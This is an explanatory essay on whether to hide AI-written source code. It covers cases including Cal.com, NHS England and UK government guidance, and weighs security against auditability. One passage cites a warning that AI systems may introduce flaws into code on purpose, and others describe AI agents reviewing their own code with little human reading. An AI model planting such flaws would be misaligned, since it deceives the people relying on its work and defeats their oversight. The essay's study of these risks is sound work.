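# Hiding AI-generated code from its users: effects on security and on oversight

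## Who can read a program's code, and what hiding it means

Source code is the text of a computer program as a programmer or an AI system writes it. Anyone who can read the source can see how the program works and look for faults to repair or exploit. Anyone may read, change and redistribute the source of open-source software, while the owners of closed-source software keep theirs from the public. Computer security specialists have argued for decades over which is safer, and two developments in AI have reopened the argument. AI systems now write much of the world's new code, often for people who never look at it. They have also become good at finding faults in code, which led some organisations to withdraw their source from public view in 2026.

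### A small program and its faults

Suppose the manager of a dental practice asks an AI system for a program that shows patients their appointments. The AI system writes a few hundred lines of source code, one of which fetches the appointment whose number appears in the web address the patient has opened.

For many programming languages, a compiler translates the source into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can read only with great effort. Decompilation is the attempt to turn a binary back into readable source. If the practice wanted patients to install the program on their own computers, it would probably give them the binary and keep the source. More likely, it will run the program as a hosted service on a machine it rents. The patient's browser then receives a page with an appointment on it, and the patient gets neither source nor binary.

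The program checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the appointment belongs to that visitor, so a patient who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address sees another patient's dental appointment. This is a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can use to gain access or do harm. An attacker can find it without the source code by trying a few numbers. But suppose the AI system also left in a test account, with a long fixed password, that opens every record. Hardly anyone would guess the password from outside, but anyone who read the source might see it in a minute. Hiding the source would therefore make the test account much harder to exploit, but it would not stop an attacker from exploiting the missing check.

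Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, call a fault in the code a hazard, which becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. If the dental program accepted requests only from the computers at the reception desk, the check would still be missing, but a stranger at home could not exploit the fault. Security people use the term zero-day only for a vulnerability that the defenders do not yet know about.

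A patch is a change that removes a fault. In this case, it adds a line that compares the logged-in patient with the name on the appointment. On a hosted service, the practice only has to install the patch once. If a vendor had sold the program to three hundred practices, each would have to install the patch, and until it did, an attacker could compare the old and new versions to find the fault. Aitel and Geer expected AI to make such comparisons so easy that every patch would amount to a public disclosure of the fault.

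The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register assigns numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities so that vendors, customers and researchers can refer to the same fault. The dental program would probably not appear there while only one practice used it, because the register mostly covers software that many organisations install. Faults in one-off programs and hosted services often never enter it, so the number of CVE entries is weak evidence about the security of such software.

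### Hidden from whom

The person who asked for a program may not see its code. The dental manager, who wanted an appointment page, could not have judged the source anyway. Many people are now in that position. Base44, an app builder for people who do not write code, passed two million users in under six months, according to *Base44 uses Claude to transform app creation from weeks to hours*, a marketing page from Anthropic, the AI company whose model Base44 uses. Base44 makes the source available in a separate tab, which its *Code tab* page describes as meant for developers who want more control.

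The patients are the program's end users. They have the most to lose from the missing check and the least chance of finding it by reading the code, because a hosted service sends them none of the program that runs on the server. The public is a wider group of potential readers, and if the practice posts the source so that helpful strangers can read it, hostile ones can download it too.

The practice can choose its independent reviewers. It might hire a security firm to read the source code under a confidentiality agreement, or a hospital group might insist on an inspection before buying the program. Regulators and courts get involved later, usually after something has gone wrong. A court can order a company to show its source code to the other side's experts while keeping it from everyone else. A developer can therefore keep code from the public and still show it to a reviewer or a judge.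 Even if the developer publishes all the code, the person who commissioned the program may never read it.

### Three ways of hiding code

Some app builders show their users something other than code. Google's *Opal* offers a way to build and share small AI apps "without looking at a single line of code", and Google hosts the apps. The maker sees a visual workflow, which Google's *Introducing Opal* describes as a chain of prompts, calls to AI models and tools that the maker can edit on screen or by describing a change. A workflow for the dental program might well show a step for looking up an appointment, but it would be much less likely to show that the step doesn't check whose appointment it is.

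Software companies usually don't publish their source code. Their programmers can read all of it, while outsiders get a binary or a hosted service.

Developers use obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code, for software that has to reach the user's machine in a form close to its source, as JavaScript programs commonly do. Packing tools merge the files, remove the comments and replace meaningful names with short meaningless ones. The program runs as before, but a person can barely follow it. A single file can undo this protection. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic released a version of its coding tool Claude Code that included a source map, a file that translates the scrambled text back into the original. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts that an intern at a blockchain startup found the map and posted the recovered code, more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew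 the package, but developers had already copied it more than 40,000 times.

Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging and said that it had exposed no customer data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that an early version of the same tool had exposed its original code in February 2025. A security researcher whom Nolan consulted worried less about direct access to Anthropic's models than about what the code revealed of the company's internal systems, which could help a capable attacker to work around safeguards. Users had already been running the scrambled program on their own machines. The source map spared readers the work of deciphering it, and Anthropic could not undo that.

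### Hidden code and unread code

Whether people can access a program's code is separate from whether anyone has read it. A company may keep its source secret while its engineers carefully review each change, and a developer may publish every line without ever having looked at most of them. From here on, "unread code" means code that no person has read, whether or not it is public.

| | People review the code before it ships | The code ships without a person reading it |
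|---|---|---|
| Published | The Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system: maintainers review proposed changes on public mailing lists | OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant: its creator says he ships code he does not read |
| Not published | Google's in-house code: AI generates most of what is new, and engineers review it | StrongDM's in-house "software factory": its rules forbid people to write or review code |

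The clearest example of unread code comes from StrongDM, which sells software that controls who may log in to a company's systems. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) set out the rules for one of its teams. People write specifications and test scenarios, and AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) write the code and revise it until it passes the scenarios. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, placed the team at the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, at which no human looks at the code.

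OpenClaw is unread in a weaker sense, because its source is public. Peter Steinberger, who built it with coding agents, said in January 2026 that he ships code he does not read, but strangers have since read parts of it. Whether people read public code depends on their time, and maintainers of open-source projects have less of it to spare. GitHub, where most of them keep their code, acknowledged in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* that a rapid rise in contributions had strained several communities, and it has added a way to cap the number of open proposals.

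The two columns overlap, because "reviewed" may mean that an engineer studied every line or only glanced at a summary and clicked. Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, describes a middle ground in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026): nearly every change gets an automated review, and a person still approves what goes in and decides how closely to look. Google's place in the table is based on the company's statement that its engineers review the code, and outsiders can't tell from that how much of it they read.

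### How much new code AI writes

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out in October that nobody has measured the share of new code that AI generates across the software industry. The clearest figures come from companies that count their own code. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025, and the company announced in April 2026 that the share had reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI generated more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI product that is used daily inside the company and has no hand-written code.

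All three companies sell AI coding tools, so they are unusually keen to use them and have a reason to advertise that use. Snap, which runs a messaging app, reported an AI-generated share of at least 65% in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The article's figures for Meta are targets, not counts.

Broader measures are lower. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives GitHub's figures for pull requests, which are developers' proposals to change a program. AI agents drafted 17% of them in March 2026 and more than 40%, some 110 million, in September. An agent's first draft may change a good deal before anyone accepts it. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code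 Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, put the share at 47% of new code. These figures measure different things, and the surveys rely on people's guesses about their own work. A fair estimate for developers in general is between two fifths and a half, with a much higher share at the companies that build the models.

Who reads the code depends on its volume as much as on the share. GitHub's figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled between March and September. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns, surely rightly, that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. "Nobody reads eight times as much code carefully," Osmani remarks. Where people still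 read the code, the work piles up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Many firms have handed some of the reading to machines. In one vendor-sponsored survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review what those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

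### Two questions about hidden code

Engineers call reliance on a secret design "security through obscurity" and usually disapprove of it. They cite the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. The dental program suggests that hiding code helps against some faults but not others, since secrecy protects the test account but leaves the missing check exposed. How much it helps overall depends largely on which sort of fault is more common and how much work an attacker with AI needs to do without the source.

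A program is auditable if someone independent of the developer can establish what it does and how it came to do it. Withholding the source code from everyone damages auditability. Publishing the code may not restore it, because someone must still read the code, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what humans can thoroughly oversee. Their concern includes flaws that an AI system introduces on purpose as well as by accident.

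Unread code also poses a legal problem. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses StrongDM, where people wrote neither the code nor the tests used to approve it, and states, "Existing legal frameworks assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work." A court could obtain the complete source code of such a program and still find no witness from the company who had read it.

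## The case for hiding the code from users and the public

People who favour hiding source code usually argue that it gives the owner time to repair flaws, not that it makes a program safe. They say AI now finds flaws in published code faster than most owners can repair them. Two organisations acted on this reasoning in the spring of 2026: Cal.com, whose software lets people book meetings in each other's calendars, and NHS England, which runs the health service in England.

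### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com had been open source for five years when it announced on 14 April 2026 that it would close its code. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Pumfleet (2026), gave security as the only reason. He argued that breaking into an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI system search an entire public codebase for flaws. He compared open source to handing attackers the blueprints to a vault. The company had tried the new AI scanners itself, but each found different flaws, so it could not tell when it had found enough.

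Pumfleet's example of the danger was a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in "the BSD kernel". The It's FOSS article *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* corrected this to OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and identified the model that found the flaw as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Cal.com closed the code of its commercial product, which had been "source-available", according to AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift in its license*. That term usually means that anyone may read the code but not freely reuse it. The company kept a separate version, Cal.diy, open under a licence that allows almost any reuse. Cal.diy handles personal scheduling, calendar connections and video calls, but lacks the features that organisations tend to pay for, such as team scheduling, company-wide login and automated workflows.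 It's FOSS noted that Cal.diy's documentation recommends it only for personal, non-production use.

Pumfleet said the production code had already "significantly diverged" from the open version, with major rewrites of authentication (the part that establishes who is logging in) and data handling. Anyone could have kept a copy of the old public code, but the more of it Cal.com has rewritten, the less an attacker learns from the copy. Pumfleet did not say how much of the code had changed, and outsiders can no longer check. In May 2026 GCVE's *CVE-2026-9349* (2026) listed an information leak in the part of Cal.diy that displays a single booking. Only Cal.com can tell whether its private code ever had or still has the same fault.

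### What researchers found while the code was open

Cal.com had good reason to rewrite its login code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66489* (2025), published in December, describes a way to log in without the right password by supplying a one-time code. OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), published a month later, describes a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could take over a user's account by supplying that user's email address at the right point.

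Gecko Security then reported a chain of faults it had found with the help of AI. *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* (Underhill, 2026) explains how the worst one worked. An attacker created an invitation to their own organisation and used it to sign up with the victim's email address and a new password. Cal.com's software checked whether that address already had an account, but under certain conditions it looked only inside the attacker's organisation. If it found no account there, it replaced the victim's password with the attacker's. Gecko also found that any logged-in user could read or delete other people's bookings, because Cal.com, which has millions of users, lacked the same check as the dental program.

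Strix, a company that builds AI agents to search for vulnerabilities, had also been reporting flaws to Cal.com for some weeks before Cal.com closed its source code (Strix, 2026).

These reports support Pumfleet's claim that AI could find serious flaws in the product, but they are weaker evidence that hiding its code would help. Gecko told Cal.com what it had found, Cal.com fixed the faults, and Underhill knew of no public evidence that anyone had exploited them. An attacker with an ordinary account could have found the booking fault without the source code, as with the dental program's fault. The sign-up fault would have been harder to guess from outside, because it depended on where the program looked for existing users.

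It therefore matters how much the source code helps an attacker, and Cal.com's supporters have given two estimates. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* quoted Huzaifa Ahmad, founder of the testing firm Hex Security, as saying that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit" than closed ones. But Ahmad's guest post on Cal.com's blog, *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, reported a much smaller effect. Access to the source raised the detection of vulnerabilities by about 20% on a public set of practice targets.

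Both figures could be right, since a tool with the source might find only a fifth more flaws but find each one several times faster. However, only the 20% figure comes with a description of a test. Ahmad also wrote that closed source "doesn't make you safe by default", and reported that the firm's agents had made 177 findings of the booking fault's type in live systems at 28 companies.

### Suspicion about Cal.com's motives

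Many programmers did not believe that security was the real reason, and It's FOSS asked whether AI was the catalyst or "the perfect scapegoat". Some commenters on Slashdot and on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, saw a familiar business pattern in which a company uses open source to attract users and then closes the parts that bring in money. The features missing from Cal.diy fit that reading. Others pointed to a newer commercial worry, that a competitor can have an AI system rewrite a published program to benefit from the code while escaping its licence.

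Someone answering for Cal.com on Hacker News said the company had been profitable and had grown by 300% a year while its code was open, and that closing it "actually hurts our business more than it benefits it". Pumfleet said Cal.com would open its code again if the situation changed, though he has not said what would have to change. Strix, which had worked with the company's engineers, believed they wanted to protect their users.

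FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026) is otherwise scornful of the company's decision, but it acknowledges that firms that want to protect their revenue usually adopt a licence that leaves the code readable and forbids others to redistribute it. Cal.com hid the code altogether, as a company worried about attackers would. A few years ago, that would have been fairly strong evidence that security was the motive. Now a company that feared AI-assisted copying would hide its code too, so the choice doesn't show which motive Cal.com had, and it may well have had both.

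### NHS England makes its repositories private

NHS England, which has no software business to protect, made a similar choice two weeks later. On 29 April 2026 it sent staff a guidance note, SDLC-8, that required teams to make every source code repository (the online folder that holds a program's code and its history) private by default. A repository could stay public only if there was an "explicit and exceptional need" and the organisation's Engineering Board approved. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption, and the remaining public repositories would become private on 11 May. Eden (2026), a former head of open technology at the health service's digital unit NHSX, opposed the move and made the note public in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*.

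The note gave a broader reason than Cal.com's. It warned that public repositories might disclose architectural decisions, configuration details and other context as well as source code, and that this mattered more now that AI models such as Mythos were capable of "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning". By combining information from hundreds of repositories, a model might work out how the systems connect, which supplier runs what and where an old component is still in use. Eden objected that most of the repositories held data sets, guidance and page designs, and that nothing in them could realistically lead to a security incident. That objection is a good answer to the worry about faulty code, but a weaker one to the worry about what a model could infer from all the repositories together.

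According to HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, the guidance followed a warning from researchers with early access to Mythos, who had found vulnerabilities in open-source software that the NHS uses. One of the researchers, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz of the non-profit Software Stewardship Lab, thought the flaws could seriously affect public services but said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

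NHS England presented the measure as a pause. A spokesperson said it was "temporarily restricting access" to some code while it assessed the new models, and that it would keep publishing code where there was a clear need (Digital Health News, *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). Saif Abed, who advises health organisations on cyber security, called this a sensible temporary step. He also expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to address it. Those two steps would make the pause useful, because hiding code doesn't fix its flaws.

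The pause has continued. Later in May, Eden counted nearly 200 repositories that the organisation had closed (*GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*), even though the Government Digital Service had by then published guidance against blanket closure. In November, Näder (2026) saw no sign of a reversal (*Public code does not stay public by itself*). Näder writes for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for publicly funded software to be public. Näder reported that four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories since May, at least 152 of them since the start of September.

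The FSFE links its figures to a list compiled by a volunteer, who also keeps copies of the withdrawn code (List, 2026, *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*). The FSFE counts repositories that are no longer at their old public addresses, so the total may include some that teams moved or retired for ordinary reasons. Even so, the disappearance of a third in six months is far more than routine tidying would explain.

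### The argument, step by step

Neither organisation fully explained its reasoning, but what they and their defenders have said can be combined into a stronger argument. This argument has four premises, each of which depends at least partly on checkable facts.

AI makes it easy to search published code for vulnerabilities, which is the best supported of the four arguments. Gecko's and Strix's reports are examples from Cal.com itself. One open-source developer on Hacker News also described a sudden rise in vulnerability reports over a few months, many about very unusual situations but some real.

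Small teams cannot repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Someone has to confirm each report, then write, test and release a patch, and Ahmad observed that this work still runs on "human timelines". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the small team behind the data-transfer tool curl, described the unprecedented pressure it was under in an account that Willison passed on. An AI system's mistakes also do more harm to a defender, who may lose customers' data or open a new hole with a bad patch, than to an attacker, who has only wasted an attempt.

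A commenter on Hacker News gave the example of a program with 100 modules whose owner spends $100,000 searching them all for flaws, or $1,000 on each. An attacker with the same budget needs only one way in, so they can pick ten modules and spend $10,000 on each. The example slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, since the owner knows which modules matter most and a repaired flaw stays repaired. The broader premise also holds only for some teams, because a company with a large security staff may keep up.

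A hosted service only has to expose its interface. According to Corbridge in *Update #47*, an attacker can observe a closed product's web pages, the requests it accepts from other programs, its settings and perhaps a stray error message. Hiding the source also forces attackers to study the product by sending requests to the live service, where the owner can record, slow down or block them, whereas someone with a copy of the source can study it for months on their own machine without the owner knowing. Experiments are needed to show how much a capable AI system can infer from those requests. Software that users install exposes more than its interface, because users receive the binary. FOSS Force cited a case in which an AI model worked out the logic of a 1986 program from its machine code alone and found a bug in it.

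The owner can still search the code for flaws in private. Cal.com's representative on Hacker News said that the company runs AI scanners, hires human testers and has a programme for outsiders who report flaws. If so, the company can search its source code while attackers can't, an advantage it would lose by publishing the code. But some owners may not look for flaws. A developer with about twenty years' experience of closed-source companies wrote in the same discussion that most of them do little about security until they get caught.

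If all four premises hold, secrecy gives a company more time to fix flaws before attackers find them. Suppose a company needs 30 days to find and fix a flaw, and an attacker with the source needs 10 days to find it. If the code is published, the attacker finds the flaw 20 days before the company fixes it. If working without the source takes five times as long, the attacker needs 50 days and the company fixes the flaw first. If it takes only 1.2 times as long, the attacker needs 12 days and still finds the flaw before it is fixed. The case for secrecy therefore depends mainly on how much longer attackers take without the source, and on whether the company actually spends its 30 days looking for flaws.

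Defenders of secrecy answer the charge of security through obscurity by saying that Kerckhoffs's rule about ciphers is a reason to build a system well, not to give attackers its design. Several people in the Hacker News discussion argued that obscurity is a mistake only when it is the main defence, and that as one layer among several it usefully makes attacks harder. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the added difficulty is worth what the owner gives up, including the help of outsiders who would have reported flaws for free.

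### Code that nobody has read

The argument may be stronger for code that nobody has read. A programmer who writes a login page by hand usually remembers its awkward parts, such as a check they meant to add later or a test account they left in, and can look there first when a warning arrives. Nobody has that knowledge of the dental program. If the practice publishes its code, the first careful reader may be an attacker's AI system, and the manager will not know where to look or whether a reported flaw is serious.

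Publishing the code would also help the dental practice less than it helps a famous project. One open-source developer on Hacker News remarked that volunteers report flaws mainly in programs with enough users for a small fraction of them to take an interest. Hardly anyone will volunteer to review one dental practice's appointment page. But an attacker who can search code for a few dollars can go through thousands of small programs in the hope of finding a test account.

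However, the practice can also have an AI system read the code before publishing anything. If that search is as thorough as the attacker's, it matters much less that no person knows the code's weak points. How much this ignorance strengthens the case for hiding the code therefore depends on whether people who ship unread code also pay for such a search, and a manager who chose an app builder to avoid thinking about code may not.

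The argument supports hiding the code from the public, and from end users wherever anyone can become one by opening an account. It gives almost no reason to hide the code from the dental manager who commissioned it or from a security firm that the practice hires, a limit its defenders seldom mention. Each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, but one manager and one reviewer add very little.

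## The case for keeping the code open

People who want code published accept that attackers will read it too. They argue that openness leads to more repairs than attacks, and that owners who hide flaws in their code tend to leave them unfixed. Many cite the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

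### Ciphers, keys and bugs

Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The famous one, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that a cipher should "not demand secrecy" and should be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

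A cipher consists of a method for scrambling messages and a key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share. Thousands of soldiers may use the same method, so the enemy will sooner or later capture a manual or a machine. Kerckhoffs's principle relies only on the key staying secret, because an army can replace a key in minutes but can't easily replace its method. Kerckhoffs also required that the correspondents be able to change the key at will.

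An ordinary bug differs from a key in Kerckhoffs's sense because nobody chose it, the owner usually doesn't know it exists, and every copy of the program has the same one. If an attacker learns of it, the owner can't issue a new one and has to find and patch the fault. The only key in the dental program is the test account's password, which the AI system left in the source code. The practice should keep passwords outside the code, where it can change them. Changing the password won't add the missing check on whose appointment a patient may see.

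Software designers should therefore apply the principle by building a program as if the attacker already had the source. Defenders of secrecy are right that this doesn't require the owner to publish it. Petitcolas points out that designers only have to treat the method as public while they create it. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* traces the slogan "no security through obscurity" to this narrower point about ciphers, and its writer, who co-wrote *Practical Unix Security*, accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan. The case for publishing needs a further reason, usually that strangers who read the code will help to get its flaws repaired.

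### What secrecy can do

Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding vulnerabilities makes repair less likely and attack more likely. Their example was a weakness in the domain name system, which translates web names into numerical addresses. Security professionals kept quiet about it, attackers learned of it long before most defenders did, and the silence probably delayed the development of a cryptographic remedy. They allowed for a short early warning to the manufacturer so that it could prepare a patch. However, their argument is about known flaws, which a company can announce promptly without showing anyone its source code.

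Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it is "in a technical sense correct". If an owner builds in the best available defences and then keeps the design private, attackers may have a harder time because they must first work out how the system runs. They oppose relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it gives the owner a false sense of safety. They don't ask owners to disclose every detail, and they support telling the developer about a flaw privately before telling the public.

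The more often attackers can try, the sooner a hidden defence stops being secret. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compared such a defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser, but the next one will have heard about it. People who attack software can usually try again and share what they learn, so Swire expected hiding to work worse for software than for a military base. A defender can restore the surprise by moving the pit, and the owner of a hosted service can do something similar by changing the code often. A vendor whose program runs on customers' machines mostly can't.

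Secrecy may also change who searches the code for flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this as a game in which each hacker picks a program to search. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, and malicious ones exploit them. A hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their skill relative to everyone else searching the same program. Their expected gain is the flaw's value to them multiplied by that chance, minus a search cost, which is zero for open programs and positive for closed ones.

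Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed program than in an open one. For example, suppose a flaw is worth $2,000 to an honest researcher, in bounty and reputation, and $20,000 to a criminal. Each has a one-in-four chance of finding it first, and working without the source costs each of them $1,000 in extra effort. The researcher can expect to lose $500 on the closed program and will look elsewhere, while the criminal will keep looking because he can still expect to make $4,000.

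This is a cost of hiding code, and Cal.com's argument largely leaves it out. But the case for secrecy depends on how long it takes to find a flaw, and the model covers only who finds it first. The model also doesn't include the owner as a player, so it leaves out flaws that the company's own scanners find first. The result also requires a good number of hackers, which a small program may never attract.

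### Exposure now and later

*Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008) separates three ideas that people often lump together. It defines security as the number and severity of a program's vulnerabilities, exposure as the likelihood of a successful attack, and risk as exposure combined with the damage an attack would do. Publishing the dental program's code would leave its security unchanged, since it would still have the same two faults. But its exposure would rise immediately, because anyone could read the test account's password.

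Hoepman and Jacobs accept this early rise but expect exposure to fall later, because readers find bugs and send in patches, and programmers take more care when strangers can see sloppy work. The exposure of a closed program gradually rises as attackers probe it or its source leaks. When parts of the Windows NT source became public, someone published an attack based on them within days. Users of a closed program may still believe it is safe, because they can't see this happening.

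They also argue that closed source leaves users with no good way to judge or repair the software they run. Users can't examine the program or choose someone else to examine it. An official evaluation helps a little, but it is expensive and applies to only one version. Only the producer can issue a patch, and the producer may take months, go out of business or drop the product, as Microsoft did with Windows NT Server 4.0. With the source, users can fix a bug themselves, pay someone else to fix it, or remove parts they don't need.

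This part of the argument is strong for software that people install, but much weaker for a hosted service. A patient who read the dental program's source could report the missing check, but couldn't install a patch on the practice's server or tell whether the server was running the published code.

The promised fall in exposure also depends on repairs substantially reducing the number of bugs. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites an objection that Eric Rescorla raised in 2004: if a program has a great many bugs, removing one leaves the total essentially unchanged. And if an AI system rewrites much of a program every few months, much of the code is always new, so the program may never leave the early period in which publication mainly helps attackers. Hoepman and Jacobs acknowledge that perhaps nobody qualified will read published code, while attackers surely will. They expect users to check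 the code if producers don't, which seems optimistic for most programs.

### The British government's guidance

On 14 May 2026, two weeks after NHS England told its staff to close their repositories, the Government Digital Service (GDS) took the opposite position in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. GDS, which sets digital standards across the British government, says the danger comes mainly from weaknesses in systems and slow repair. It says publishing the source doesn't create those weaknesses but can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis". GDS adds that AI may increase this effect, which matters most where maintenance is weak.

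"Modestly" is a judgement. GDS cites user research for its general view of where the danger lies, but does not measure how much faster an attacker with AI works when the source is available. Its advice on repair applies whatever the size of that effect. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, teams need agreed deadlines for patches whether or not their code is public.

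GDS lets departments close code as an exception. A team that wants to do so must write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publishing the code would add to the attacker's abilities, and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception must be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved. NHS England had instead required teams to justify keeping code public.

Writing a threat model can make it unnecessary to hide the code, because the writer may find a flaw that can be fixed instead. The dental practice might write that a criminal who read the source could find the test account and download every patient's records. The practice would then presumably delete the account.

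GDS also sets a minimum standard for code that departments publish and the services that run on it. Each repository needs a named owner, a maintenance plan and a monitored address for reports of flaws. Teams must design for security from the start, scan automatically for vulnerabilities and meet deadlines for serious patches. They must keep passwords and keys out of every repository, public or private, and remove details such as internal network addresses where these would make an attack much easier. That last requirement partly addresses NHS England's worry about what a model could infer from configuration details.

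A team that can't meet the standard may not rely on secrecy instead. It should get the staff it needs or shut the service down. This is demanding for anyone running code that no one has read. The dental manager has no one who could assess a report or check a patch, so by this standard the practice should hire someone or stop using the program.

GDS warns that closing code late may achieve little, because researchers or attackers may already have copied even an obscure repository. Closure can also be hard to reverse, because the private version drifts away from the public one and the work needed to publish safely grows. GDS also worries that a broad appeal to "AI" as a reason for closure would set a precedent that any department could follow.

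### Guidance without enforcement

NHS England did not reverse course after the guidance appeared. In *Open by Default After AI*, published by the Open Source Security Foundation in September, Kimmich and John (2026) call this a failure of governance. NHS England had policies in favour of open source, but managers set them aside after an alarming briefing. GDS standards apply across government, but enforcement is inconsistent and NHS England has considerable independence.

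Kimmich and John found a similar weakness in the United States. Until the government rescinded the rule in January 2026, federal agencies had to obtain a declaration from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. Kimmich and John see more promise in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act may enforce the prompt repair that GDS wants, but it won't keep repositories open, because a company with entirely closed source can comply and the Act doesn't cover most code that public bodies publish.

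They also argue that fear of one powerful model is a poor reason to close code. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models anyone can download were about four or five months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability. If code were closed only until the danger from Mythos was understood, models with no access controls would soon pose the same danger. This is a good objection to calling the NHS closure temporary, but a weaker one to closure itself, because an owner who believes that secrecy slows attackers will want it even more once every attacker has such a model.

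### Sharing the cost of an audit

AI has also given supporters of open source a newer, financial argument. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, based it on AISI's test of Mythos, which used a simulated attack on a company network. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, and cost about $12,500. The models kept making progress as their budgets grew. If that holds in general, Breunig reasoned, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do, and many companies that rely on one open library can together outspend almost anyone. Willison (2026) similarly argued that everyone who uses a library benefits from the tokens anyone spends on securing it.

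The possible savings are large. Discourse (2026), whose open-source forum software runs more than 22,000 online communities, responded to Cal.com's announcement by promising to stay open. It estimated that a full AI scan of its code would cost $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 on a subscription. The retail price comes to about nine cents per community. If each community had its own AI-written forum program of similar size, scanning them all would cost $44 million at retail prices.

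Discourse has AI agents examine its code piece by piece. Before a person looks at a suspected flaw, an agent must write a test that demonstrates it in a working copy of the software. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that the company had found through these scans.

However, a closed-source vendor with 22,000 customers can spread the cost of a scan in the same way. The saving comes from many people using the same code, whether or not they can read it. Discourse's own team ran the scans that led to those 50 fixes, and Cal.com's team can do the same in private. With open code, customers and strangers can also pay for further searches without the vendor's permission and check whether the vendor has been doing its job. Discourse also believes that its own staff search harder when the code is public, because they assume that others are looking.

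### Who pays, and who repairs

Nobody is obliged to pay for an audit of shared code. Suppose a thorough audit and the repairs cost $10,000 and would be worth $500 to each of 100 companies. Together the companies would gain $50,000, but none would gain enough to justify paying for the work alone, and each would prefer that another company paid. Hall and colleagues also note that those who benefit from open-source software don't have a proportionate incentive to develop it.

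The best-known case is OpenSSL, the encryption library in which researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. Much of the web relied on it, yet its foundation typically received only $2,000 a year in donations, according to eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* More than 96% of codebases contain open-source software, *Building a Method* (2026) reports, but small groups or individuals still often maintain it. After flaws in the programming language PHP disrupted a large share of websites in October 2026, Quintin (2026) complained in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP still depended on a few volunteers for maintenance, and called on corporations to contribute money and people.

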